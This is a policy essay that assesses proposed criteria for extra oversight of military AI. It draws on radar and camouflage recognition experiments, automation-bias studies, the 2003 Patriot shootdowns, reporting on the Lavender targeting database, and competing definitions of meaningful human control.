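The lethal-force condition expressly includes semi-autonomous targeting, so it covers a drone when an operator picks a tank on a screen and the model only keeps the drone pointed at it. The drone is the harder case here because a manufacturer could say that the model decides nothing. Including it is justified because, if the tank drives behind a barn and a tractor comes out on the other side, the model's output determines which vehicle the drone hits.

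Israel's Lavender database qualifies because it recommends targets. The paper's list of 26 example systems includes it, along with Project Maven, the Pentagon's targeting and intelligence software. The Pentagon's senior review could apply to the Harpy but not to Lavender, while the learning test covers Lavender but not the Harpy. Only a drone that uses a learned model to choose its own targets clearly needs extra oversight under both tests.

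Simmons-Edler and colleagues leave out the Harpy because they consider it predictable and think that earlier regulations already cover it. It is predictable only in the sense that an engineer can work out from the design which signals will attract it. The design doesn't show what the weapon will hit, because that also depends on who is transmitting in the area that day. Still, a commander who knows which signals attract the Harpy can check for other transmitters before launching it, whereas one using a learned model may not know what to check for.

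The paper's wider purpose also helps to explain the omission. Two of the five kinds of risk it lists are about universities: military secrecy could restrict what AI researchers publish, and defence programmes could draw researchers away from civilian work. A Harpy poses neither risk, so using machine learning as the criterion makes more sense if the aim is to protect AI research as well as the people near a target.

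The case for the test has three premises: machine-learning systems fail in ways that older automation does not, existing rules do not address those failures, and the test covers the systems prone to them.

### How far recognition falls when conditions change

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, November 2026) reports a radar experiment on how learned systems fail. It used synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and in any weather. The pictures came from *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a public collection covering 40 types of civilian vehicle. Shaya trained a neural network on 19,584 pictures of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then tested it on 77,791 pictures from a factory site, a built-up area and woodland.

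The network correctly identified 96.8 per cent of vehicles in pictures that Shaya had held back from the sandstone and soil scenes, but 22.8 per cent in the new scenes. Random guessing would score 2.5 per cent.

To find out what the network was relying on, Shaya blanked out the vehicles and trained another copy on the backgrounds alone. This copy still named the missing vehicle 75.6 per cent of the time in familiar scenes, but only 6.9 per cent of the time in new ones, so evidently the backgrounds in the training pictures had indicated which vehicle was present. When a network saw only a square around each vehicle, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8 per cent. The wider background had therefore caused some of the errors, but most of the drop in accuracy between familiar and new scenes remained. A larger model that had first trained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, at 16.8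 per cent.

These numbers do not measure how often a weapon would err. The network had to distinguish 40 vehicles, including 13 cars and 15 trucks, and confusing two cars counted as much as confusing a car with a truck. A model that only has to tell tanks from buses might do far better. The change from plain ground to cluttered scenes was also severe. Still, the 96.8 per cent score did not predict how the network would perform elsewhere, and that problem applies to weapons too.

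Shaya also changed the angle at which the radar pointed down. In one version, the network was trained on pictures of all 40 vehicles at a shallow angle of 15 degrees, but only 30 of them at 60 degrees. When Shaya tested it at 60 degrees, it recognised those 30 fairly well (68.6 per cent) and the other ten hardly at all (9.0 per cent). It labelled 89.5 per cent of the pictures of the ten as one of the 30 it had been trained on at that angle. An operator would find this failure hard to notice, because the system would succeed on most vehicles and give little reason to doubt it on the rest. But Shaya points out that a radar's angle is always known, so software could refer a picture to an analyst whenever the training data has no close match.

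In war, the enemy also changes conditions on purpose. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of camouflage. The team, mostly from the Dutch research organisation TNO, trained a detector on 360 ordinary photographs of 15 types of military vehicle and tested it on seven of those types. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines locating a vehicle in the picture with naming it correctly, the detector scored 86.6 on 190 photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on 303 of camouflaged ones. Most of the photographs were close-ups in which the vehicle was easy to see, so the detector's main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart.

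The team used an image-editing model to add artificial foliage and netting to the training photographs, which raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9 and closed slightly less than half the gap. Even painting black bars across the photographs raised it to 62.6. With only 24 training photographs per vehicle, the original detector was probably more fragile than one a defence contractor would build. But the remedy worked best for camouflage that the editing model could imitate. For multi-spectral camouflage, which the editing model reproduced poorly, the score fell from 75.4 to 70.9 after the same training, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Engineers can prepare a model for changes they foresee and can simulate, but an enemy will look for changes they haven't prepared for.

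Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, also found that detectors lost accuracy on aerial pictures of unfamiliar places. Training on AI-generated images improved results by 4 to 23 per cent over training only on pictures from the original place.

The loss can also be hard to notice during use, when nobody has the correct answers to compare with. According to *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), a common way of estimating a radar detector's accuracy from its own outputs tends to give too high a figure after conditions change. The paper offers a better estimate that uses the mix of labels in the training data as a reference.

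All this shows that learned systems can fail badly when conditions change, but the premise's other claim, that older automation does not fail in the same way, is weaker. Shaya notes that researchers showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods of the time were exploiting the backgrounds in a standard set of military radar images. The problem therefore predates today's neural networks and seems to affect methods that rely on example pictures more generally. A regulator who defines machine learning as neural networks would miss some of these methods.

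Software that was not trained on examples can also meet conditions its designers did not expect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a software module that works in Celsius inside a system that expects Fahrenheit. Similarly, a flare draws a heat-seeking missile away from an aircraft by exploiting a fixed rule about heat. In both cases, an engineer can state the assumption that failed and could in principle have found it by reading the design. Shaya, by contrast, needed extra experiments to learn that the network was using the ground around the vehicle, and those experiments still did not explain most of the errors.

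A more defensible premise is that both kinds of system fail when conditions change, but it is harder to predict when a learned one will. This justifies extra testing of learned systems, but it does not justify treating older ones as safe.

### Whether existing rules address these failures

Directive 3000.09 already contains rules relevant to these failures. Besides testing, it requires operator training that explains the system's limitations "in realistic operational conditions" and controls that operators can readily understand, according to the Congressional Research Service. Breaking Defense reports that the 2023 version also incorporates the Pentagon's AI ethics principles, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

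Simmons-Edler and colleagues accept that the directive has sensible goals, including review after a model changes, but say it gives little guidance on meeting them. It does not specify how large an update must be before a model needs retesting, or how often to re-evaluate a model that keeps learning. If a contractor retrained a drone's recognition model every week on new footage from the front, testing every version in full might be impossible, but testing only the original would miss whatever the retraining changed. NOTUS likewise reported in June 2026 that the directive lacked specific testing protocols for AI.

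The paper rates British guidance from 2024 more highly. That guidance proposes certification, outside audits and a list of decisions that nobody may delegate to a machine. But it is not a binding regulatory framework, and it leaves open how to validate a model that changes.

Rules also do little if people ignore them. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog on Pentagon weapons and projects with AI capabilities. Officials said these weapons and projects did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. A new oversight criterion would not fix that, and programme offices might neglect it too.

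Even if the existing rules are too vague, regulators may not need a new test for which systems they cover. The directive already covers drones that use machine learning, so the Pentagon could define what counts as a major model update without changing which weapons need review. A new test matters most for software such as the targeting database, which the directive does not treat as a weapon. The premise that existing rules are inadequate is largely right for that software, at least in the case of the directive.

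U.S. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), that would set review and verification requirements for "autonomous weapon systems and artificial intelligence capabilities". Because the bill lists AI capabilities separately, its requirements could also cover AI that is not part of an autonomous weapon.

### Construction as a stand-in for behaviour

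The test proposed by Simmons-Edler and colleagues is only partly behaviour-based, although they describe it that way and contrast it with labels such as "fully autonomous". Officials apply the learning condition mainly by looking at how engineers built the system, and the lethal-force condition by looking at what people use it for. They don't have to observe the system in operation, so they are using its construction and purpose to guess whether it is likely to behave badly.

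Dependence on machine learning is a sensible criterion for oversight because officials have to decide whether to review a system before they have the results of that review. They can find out whether a drone contains a neural network much more easily than how it will behave in a snowstorm. But officials who use the criterion to guess how reliable a system is can be wrong in either direction. A learned model that recognises one kind of ship against open water might be very dependable, while a set of written rules for identifying hostile aircraft might have a fatal gap.

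Conn and colleagues prefer to judge each capability by its use. They propose a public database with an entry for each capability, such as facial recognition, listing its uses, programming techniques and known risks. In their example, an army could use facial recognition to identify its own soldiers, to find one wanted person, or to attack everyone wearing glasses. Similar models might serve all three uses, so officials learn little from knowing only the technique.

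The lethal-force condition removes part of this disagreement, since a learned model that only helps a robot avoid obstacles or checks soldiers' faces at a gate would normally fall outside the test. The disagreement over dangerous weapons that use no machine learning remains.

Other writers would draw the line within machine learning. Cummings (2025), in *Prohibiting Generative AI in Any Form of Weapon Control*, wants to ban generative AI, which produces text or images, from controlling or guiding any weapon until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations (confident but false outputs). This rule would apply to a chatbot directing a drone but not to a drone whose model only labels vehicles. It addresses one source of unreliability but leaves out the kind of recognition failure that Shaya and the TNO team measured.

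### The rule-based fallback

The learning condition applies only if machine learning is *necessary* for the system to function, and a manufacturer could exploit that word. For example, the manufacturer of a drone that uses a learned model to find tanks could add a simple rule that makes the drone fly to the last known coordinates and explode if the model is off. The drone could then complete an attack without machine learning, so the manufacturer could claim that learning is not necessary and that no extra oversight applies, even though the model would still choose what to hit in most attacks.

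Simmons-Edler and colleagues do not discuss fallbacks, but their wording suggests a way to handle them. The lethal-force condition refers to a *capability* that requires machine learning, so officials can examine each of the drone's capabilities separately. The drone can fly to fixed coordinates without the model, but it needs the model to find a tank that has moved, and that capability brings the drone within the test.

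The criterion is harder to apply when a system has a fallback that performs the same task less well. The drone might, for instance, have a written rule for attacking any hot object about the size of a tank. Officials could then switch off the model and repeat the trials. If the drone finds 90 of 100 tanks with the model and 40 without it, the model is necessary for the performance that the military is paying for. If the result barely changes, the manufacturer can remove the model, and the criterion would then legitimately no longer cover the drone.

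The criterion might be simpler if it dropped "necessary" and covered any system in which a learned model's output can affect an attack. This would cover a few more components, such as a learned filter that sharpens the camera picture. Including them may be reasonable, since a filter that smooths away a red cross on a roof can also contribute to a death.

A fallback may well make a system safer, as when a drone stops using its model in unfamiliar terrain and returns to base. Reviewers should give the manufacturer credit for this, but a system with a fallback should still be reviewed.

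### Assessing the risk before the review

The learning condition also requires that the methods "pose AI-specific risks". Taken literally, this is circular, because officials would need to know about a risk, such as a model performing worse in unfamiliar environments, before they could order the review meant to identify it.

Shaya's network shows how this could go wrong. A developer who tested it only on sandstone and bare soil could truthfully report no sign of the listed risks, and the system would then be exempt from the tests on new scenes that exposed them. Worse testing would reveal fewer risks and so make it easier to argue for an exemption.

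The best reply is that the clause explains why machine learning matters and does not add something for officials to prove. The paper gives this reading some support. After setting out the test, it says that systems meeting both conditions are "likely to introduce" the new kinds of failure, which would be an odd thing to say if officials had already established those risks to apply the test. A short version of the test in one of the paper's diagrams also leaves out the clause.

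Medicine regulators require trials of a new drug because new drugs can have unknown side effects, without first asking for proof that this one does. A rule could treat machine learning the same way and drop the clause about risks. Almost every learned model would then meet the learning condition, so limiting the number of reviews would depend almost entirely on the lethal-force condition.

A compromise would be to presume that learned systems are risky and let developers argue otherwise, but this would save little work except for very simple models. To rebut the presumption, a developer would need good evidence of how the system behaves in unfamiliar conditions, and collecting that evidence is most of the work of a review.

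### Dangerous systems that do not learn

Weapons that follow hand-written rules can also kill people by mistake. In 2003, Patriot launchers shot down friendly aircraft without using a neural network. A naval mine cannot tell a warship from a passenger ferry unless it is equipped to do so. If the purpose of extra oversight is to prevent wrongful deaths, it seems strange for the criterion to exclude these weapons.

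Simmons-Edler and colleagues would answer that other rules already apply to older systems. Their test is meant to add scrutiny to learned systems without reducing it for older ones. This answer holds up fairly well for the Harpy, which would normally need the directive's senior review, and for mines, which have their own body of law. A military can also have more than one reason to review a weapon. A Pentagon official quoted by Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, observed that not all autonomous weapons would use AI, so a military that worries about both autonomy and AI needs rules for both.

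Neither the learning test nor the directive would cover a targeting database built from written rules. For example, an analyst could give people five points for phoning a known militant, three for visiting a certain building and four for changing phones often, and the software could recommend everyone with more than ten points as a target. It might well recommend the militant's doctor.

Unlike a learned model, the points system has rules that a lawyer can read, so the lawyer can ask about doctors before anyone uses the list. But somebody has to be required to show the lawyer the rules. The lack of a learned model may make the review quicker, but it is a poor reason to skip it. If targeting software needed review only when it used machine learning, a developer could also avoid review by replacing the model with a cruder points system that made more mistakes.

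The test therefore works better as an addition to other criteria than as a replacement for them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues mostly present it this way, but they are too confident in describing software that earlier regulations never mention as "already covered by prior regulations".

### Software that advises commanders

The lethal-force condition includes any learned capability that "contributes to decision making or advising" on lethal force. Before approving a strike, a commander in a modern headquarters may use separate programs to translate intercepted phone calls, sort satellite pictures and summarise reports. If each of these programs counts as contributing, the condition could cover most of the learned software in the headquarters.

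The paper's 26 examples do not settle where contribution to lethal force ends. Seven are command systems, including Defense Llama, a language model from the company Scale AI, whose listed uses range from targeting to "report synthesis". The list also includes the THeMIS, an Estonian ground robot described as having autonomous navigation and "potentially targeting". Navigation alone would not normally satisfy the lethal-force condition, so the robot's place on the list depends on a capability it may not have. Since the paper's list includes uncertain cases, officials in different countries are likely to disagree about many more.

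One possible reply is that the wide coverage is intended. Software can shape a lethal decision without carrying it out, and older definitions miss such software for that reason. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, supports this reply. It argues that decision-support systems need legal and technical checks throughout their lives, including but not limited to the legal review of new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. On this view, excluding advisory software because there is so much of it would leave out some of the systems that most affect who gets killed.

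A narrower condition could reduce the burden by covering only learned software that names, ranks or recommends a target, an attack or a weapon, or that estimates the harm an attack would do. It would still cover the Lavender database and a chatbot that suggests munitions, but not translation or weather forecasting. Officials could usually apply this condition by looking at what the software displays.

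But the narrower wording would also exclude the program that summarises reports. Suppose a 40-page file on a building mentions once that a school has moved into the ground floor, and the summary leaves that out. The program has recommended nothing, and every sentence it produced may be true. The officer who approves the strike would have to read the full file to find the school, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

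## Whether human approval should exempt a system

The officer who reads that summary still has to approve the strike, and a common view is that this approval is the safeguard. If nothing happens until a person agrees, the software might seem to need no more oversight than a map does. The argument for exempting such systems goes like this:

- A person makes the decision to use force.
- That person can notice when the machine is wrong, and refuse.
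- The rules that bind anyone who uses force, such as the law of war and a commander's orders, are therefore enough.

The United States exempts semi-autonomous weapons for similar reasons. If human approval always exempted a system, the database that recommends people would never receive extra oversight, because an officer approves each name. The drone with a learned model would also be exempt whenever an operator picks its target, as would the Phalanx in manual mode. The naval mine and the roaming Harpy would still be covered. This exemption would undo most of what the machine-learning criterion adds, since that criterion applies whether or not a person approves.

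When a system needs human approval, a person usually does make the decision formally. But Blanchard and Bruun point out that software which ranks targets affects which ones its user looks at, so part of the decision happens before the user sees anything. The argument for exempting such systems depends mainly on the approver catching errors. Suppose software makes 100 nominations and 10 are wrong. If approvers catch nine of the ten, one wrongful strike gets through, and if they catch only one, nine get through. The rate of wrongful strikes is the software's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that approvers miss, so estimating it requires both figures.

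### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and later an American F/A-18, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly from enemy aircraft. Human mistakes and the Army's practice of relying on automatic settings also contributed.

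Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US policy group, recounts both incidents in an April 2026 paper that draws on a study by Army researcher John Hawley. In the Tornado incident, the missile hit the aircraft less than ten seconds after the operator detected it. ARI argues that at such speeds the choice between manual and automatic mode hardly matters, because the operator has no time to examine the computer's answer and override it.

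The F/A-18 incident happened after the Army had tried to fix the problem by putting the launchers on standby, so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before they could fire. When a tactical director ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, the system automatically began an engagement. According to Hawley, the director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. The extra step failed because the person taking it misunderstood what it did, and a few more seconds might not have helped.

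Two accidents are too few to estimate how often crews miss errors, especially without a count of the false alarms that crews correctly ignored, but the same difficulties recur in other air-defence failures. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) draws on the two Patriot incidents and the shooting down of airliners in 1988, 2014 and 2020. Operators of air-defence systems may have almost nothing to do for long periods and then have to act at once. They may not understand how the system works, and they often have only a couple of seconds to decide.

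Human approvers can also make things worse. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Anyone assessing whether human approval makes a system safer therefore has to count the errors approvers add as well as those they remove.

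### Lavender

The best-known allegations of careless approval concern Lavender, Israel's database for identifying suspected militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers and reported in +972 Magazine in April 2024 that, early in the Gaza war, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. The officers reportedly knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

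The Israeli military replied that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people to attack, and that its analysts must examine each target independently. Citing later reporting, Kahn and colleagues write that the claim about officers having only seconds to decide was probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before a strike.

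Neither account makes a good case for exemption. If officers did spend 20 seconds checking that a target was male, they would have caught a woman carrying a militant's phone but not a man the software had wrongly labelled a militant. If the explanation is the level of confidence that commanders accepted, the most important decision was where to set that level. Commanders would have made that decision in advance for a very large number of people, and an officer looking at one name would not reconsider it. Institutional review is better suited to examining it.

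Faster software also gives approvers more to do. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites press reports that Israel used to run out of good targets during its wars, but that AI, including a system called the Gospel that recommends places to bomb, helped it find new targets faster than it attacked the old ones. If recommendations rise tenfold and the number of qualified officers stays the same, each recommendation gets a tenth of the attention, even if nobody has told the officers to be less careful.

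### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it. Horowitz and Kahn tested for it in 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants compared an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with part of the picture obscured and either seven or ten seconds to look.

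In most of these rounds, participants then received advice that they were told came from an AI or a human analyst. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep their first answer or change it.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people with the most. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could leave an operator worse at checking a system than no course at all. The result for the most knowledgeable and experienced group is less certain, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

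In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers after 6.5 per cent of the advice, and the public after 11.6 per cent. (The paper's summary table gives higher rates, 14 and 23 per cent, but the cadets' rate is still lower.) In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, the public followed wrong advice from the AI in 9 per cent of trials. About half the advice was wrong, so the public probably followed roughly 18 per cent of the wrong advice.

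The paper concludes that cadets are less prone to automation bias and suggests that their training may be the reason. This would support the exemption argument, but the cadets were also much better at the task to begin with. They identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, while the public managed 52 per cent, about what a person would score by guessing between friend and enemy. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so the cadets may have changed fewer answers because they knew more about the aircraft, whatever they thought of AI.

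Cadets in the experiment hardly distinguished between AI and human advisers, but they changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent against 4.6). Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, which it would be in real life if the description were true. But the adviser described as extensively tested was as likely to be wrong as the other one, and the cadets had no way of knowing that. Sensible approvers rely on what they have heard about a system's testing, so if their approval exempted the system from testing, they would lose the evidence they need to judge how far to trust it.

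Behavioural research on soldiers remains scarce. Earlier surveys summarised by Kahn and colleagues found that some military respondents trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how to use and oversee it. People's stated views, and their choices in a 12-minute survey exercise with no lives at risk, may not predict what they do when they are tired and have dozens of recommendations to review.

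A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, also cited in the West Point paper, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely. As software improves, approvers may therefore catch a smaller share of its remaining errors. The software and approver together may still be safer overall, because there are fewer errors to catch, but most of that safety would come from the software, which the exemption leaves unreviewed.

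### What would make approval count

An approver can stop a bad strike only if they have enough time, some independent information, an understanding of the system, and the authority to refuse. The time needed depends on what must be checked. An approver watching live video may see within seconds that a supposed tank is a bulldozer, while finding out whether a suspect has given his phone to his brother could take an analyst an afternoon.

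Independent information is often the hardest to provide. In the easier rounds of the aircraft experiments, people could compare the picture with the guide. In some harder rounds one of the identifying features was completely hidden, and Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their analysis of bias because participants could not verify the advice. An officer using a targeting database may be closer to the position of participants in the harder rounds. If the screen shows a name, a score and the phone records that produced the score, the officer can check only whether the software has read its own data correctly. A source the software did not use, such as an informant or recent video of the house, would give the officer a reason to disagree.

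The approver also has to understand how the system behaves, but not what every number inside a neural network does. It would help a drone operator more to know that the model does badly in woodland or confuses two particular vehicles. The tactical director in the second Patriot incident needed to know that the launchers would fire automatically once they were made ready.

Authority to refuse depends on an officer's working conditions as well as on having the option to say no. An officer will feel pressure to agree if headquarters wants 100 strikes a day, or if every rejection requires a written report but approvals don't. Bode also describes an "action bias", a tendency to prefer acting to doing nothing even when acting could have bad consequences.

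Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who proposed the machine-learning criterion, would go further and ban AI that gives orders to soldiers, such as a headset that orders a rifleman to shoot at a particular window. Such a system reverses the roles that the exemption assumes, because the machine chooses and the person carries out the choice. Writers on military ethics call this a minotaur, after the monster with a bull's head and a man's body.

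The ban would be harder to apply to software that only makes suggestions. If commanders expect soldiers to follow every suggestion, the suggestions are effectively orders, and a military could avoid the ban by rewording the software's messages. Officials would have to ask whether soldiers can refuse without being punished, and whether they ever do. They would also have to decide whether the ban covers an AI that tells a lorry driver which road to take. A ban limited to orders about using force would exclude such directions, but it might also exclude an order to drive into an ambush.

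Bode recommends that militaries first specify the person's role, such as correcting the system's errors, stopping it in an emergency, slowing decisions down, or ensuring that somebody is accountable. These roles have different requirements. For example, an officer can be accountable for a strike without having had any way to discover that it was a mistake.

All these conditions concern how people use a system in practice, so a military cannot know that approval works without collecting evidence, which the exemption would excuse it from doing. It makes more sense to treat approval as a safeguard that reviewers assess. For example, reviewers could slip known errors into a training exercise and see how many the approvers reject. A good result might justify a lighter review of the rest of the system.

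### One set of rules or two

If human approval does not exempt decision-support systems, rule-makers still have to decide whether to put them under the same rules as autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) compare the two kinds of system with this question in mind. The user of an autonomous weapon makes the legal judgments before switching it on, and the danger is that conditions change afterwards. With decision support, the user makes those judgments after seeing the system's output, and the danger is relying on it too heavily.

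States could add decision support to the existing international talks on autonomous weapons, set up a separate process for it, or deal with it only through general discussions of military AI.

The existing talks have produced more than a decade of work on how people and machines share targeting tasks, and many of the ideas, such as audit trails and clear chains of command, apply to both decision support systems and autonomous weapons. The boundary between the two is also blurred. The Patriot is a kind of decision support in manual mode and an autonomous weapon in auto-fire mode, and a database whose users approve everything it suggests becomes an autonomous weapon in practice. Separate sets of rules could overlap or conflict, and a military might choose whichever label carried lighter duties.

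The main United Nations talks have mostly avoided tying their work to any particular technology. That approach suits mines and guns, but Blanchard and Bruun warn that it could overlook problems specific to AI. Adding decision support to those talks could also crowd out discussion of weapons, because it includes supply planning and war games. A separate process could borrow from the regulation of AI in medicine and policing, though it would need time and new expertise. Leaving the subject to general discussions would be flexible but would probably produce only high-level principles. Blanchard and Bruun think the evidence could justify any of these three options, and they recommend that states consider a separate process.

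A national military can use one test to decide which systems need review, then ask different questions about each kind. For a weapon that attacks by itself, reviewers would focus on where and for how long it may operate. For a database, they would focus on what the human approver can see and how often the approver disagrees.

Without a common test, rules on weapons can miss systems used for targeting, as American practice shows. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, describes three systems that the Army tested in a 2020 exercise. TITAN is a ground station that combines data from many sources, Prometheus uses those data to recognise threats and produce coordinates, and FIRESTORM pairs each target with a weapon. Together they cover most of the work between spotting a target and firing at it. But none of them is a weapon system, so Directive 3000.09 does not cover them, and they would probably also escape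 the usual legal review of new weapons.

### Control, judgment and limits set in advance

Supporters of meaningful human control and supporters of appropriate human judgment disagree partly about whether approval is worth anything. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) explains that the United States avoids the word "control" because it suggests that a weapon must depend on constant human input. An American statement to the United Nations talks gave the example of an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve its recommendations. That operator has control but exercises little judgment. Conversely, an engineer or commander can exercise judgment through automation by deciding beforehand what a weapon will do.

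This is a strong objection to the exemption, and it comes from a government whose own policy exempts weapons when an operator picks the targets. However, a standard of "appropriate" judgment sets no minimum, so a military can describe almost any arrangement as appropriate to the circumstances, and critics have nothing definite to measure it against.

Meaningful human control can be more definite, but its supporters disagree on what it requires. DiNapoli compares definitions from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (a group of academics), the Center for a New American Security (a think tank), Article 36 (a campaign group) and the Red Cross.

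| Proposed by | What the person must know | Must someone be able to intervene? | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arms control committee, 2014 | Everything relevant about the target area | Yes, rapidly | Active thought and enough time to deliberate |
| Center for a New American Security, 2015 | Enough to ensure the attack is lawful | No | A tested weapon and trained operators |
| Article 36, 2016 | The aim, the technology and the context | Yes, in time | Predictable technology and accountability |
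| Red Cross, 2017 | The weapon, its surroundings and how they interact | Yes | Limits on tasks, targets, place and time |

DiNapoli thinks requiring the ability to intervene is too strict and conflicts with what states already do. The article's own test is whether a person can "understand and shape" a system's outcomes at any stage. It would apply to targeting software as well as weapons, and a person who approved results without understanding them would fail it. The test is easy to remember but doesn't specify how much understanding is enough.

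Wood (2026), an ethicist at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that people can control a weapon entirely in advance. Suppose an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its user can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night when farmers are indoors. The user can also set it to attack only objects that match several sensor readings at once. Nobody supervises the attack, but the user has ruled out most of the ways it could go wrong. Soldiers already rely on this kind of control when they fire long-range artillery.

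Under this view, people may have better control over an unsupervised weapon than over a database whose output a person approves. Wood calls a weapon used this way "will-extending", because the user must think through the whole attack before launch. Decision support can be "will-offloading", because the machine gives its answer first and the person may defer to it. The distinction depends on how people use a system, and Wood accepts that good design and training can keep decision support from replacing judgment.

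The argument is a persuasive reply to the claim that only live supervision counts, but it doesn't justify exempting weapons from review, because it assumes that users act in good faith and know the weapon's limits. Finding a learned model's limits may take thousands of test pictures. Wood's idea of control is also undemanding. On this view, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air still controls it and is only using it with gross negligence, so a weapon can be under control and still be far too dangerous to use.

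The United Nations talks have since moved to a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The phrase combines the two positions but does not specify which requirements apply when there is no time to approve an attack.

### A minimum decision time

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous lethal attack. Officials could measure compliance with this rule, whereas the Senate bill's supervision rules set no number of seconds. Operational commanders could waive the delay if the mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be excluded. A military that wanted to remove the person from the decision would therefore have to justify doing so.

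The figure comes partly from research on how long drivers need to understand a traffic scene when an automated car hands over control. According to ARI, people grasp very little in under about three seconds, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven. But drivers already know what a road should look like. An operator who has to tell an ambulance from an army truck on a grainy thermal image may need longer, and the driving research doesn't cover checking intelligence about a person.

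ARI also writes that the distinction between manual and automatic operation becomes meaningless at ten seconds or less. If so, five seconds is far too short for approval to do any good. The paper partly addresses this problem by calling five seconds a conservative minimum that preserves "some possibility of intervention" and by saying that operators also need training, good displays and a culture that encourages them to question the machine. The delay is therefore a reasonable minimum but a poor ground for exemption. The 20 seconds that officers reportedly spent on each Lavender target would satisfy it.

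A law that sets a minimum review time would also have to specify whether that time applies to each target or to a whole group. If a swarm finds 40 vehicles and each requires five seconds of review, a single operator needs three minutes and 20 seconds. If five seconds can cover the whole group, the operator has an eighth of a second for each vehicle, which a carelessly written rule would allow even though it defeats the rule's purpose.

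### Missile defence

Defending a ship or a base against missiles is the hardest case for all these proposals, because delay can kill the people the weapon protects. A missile travelling at 900 metres a second covers 4.5 kilometres in five seconds, which is farther than a gun like the Phalanx can usefully shoot, so a crew that waited that long might have no chance to fire.

If attacks approved by a human were exempt, the Patriot would need extra review in auto-fire mode but not in manual mode. But if the operator has under ten seconds to decide, the two modes may be about equally dangerous to a friendly aircraft. A manufacturer could also gain the exemption by adding an approval button, even if the crew had too little time to use it properly.

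The robot arms control committee's definition would rule out automatic missile defence, since nobody has time to deliberate about each target. This is Wood's main objection to demanding control over individual attacks. The Red Cross definition is easier to satisfy, because a crew can watch a Phalanx and switch it off. However, a person who has two seconds to intervene may do so only after the first burst. The American standard allows such weapons, but it would probably also have allowed the Patriot as the Army used it in 2003, so it does little to distinguish a good arrangement from a bad one.

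ARI's minimum time would not apply, because the proposal excludes time-critical defences. That exclusion is sensible, but it means the rule would not have covered the Patriot, whose accidents are among the main evidence for the rule.

Control in advance fits missile defence best. A ship's crew can restrict the gun to certain directions, set it to fire only at fast objects heading for the ship, and leave it in manual mode until an attack is likely. This works well on an empty sea, but it worked less well over Iraq, where friendly aircraft shared the airspace with enemy missiles and the Patriot's own means of telling them apart had failed. The limits keep people safe only if anything that must not be hit is outside them or the system can reliably recognise it.

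For these weapons, most of the useful human decisions come well before an attack, when engineers test the identification equipment, planners set safe routes for friendly aircraft and instructors teach crews what each mode does. Institutional review can cover all of this without slowing the response to a missile. The human step that the Army had already added did not prevent the second Patriot shootdown, but a reviewer who asked what the launchers would do when somebody made them ready might have.

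## Consequences and circumstances of use as the criterion

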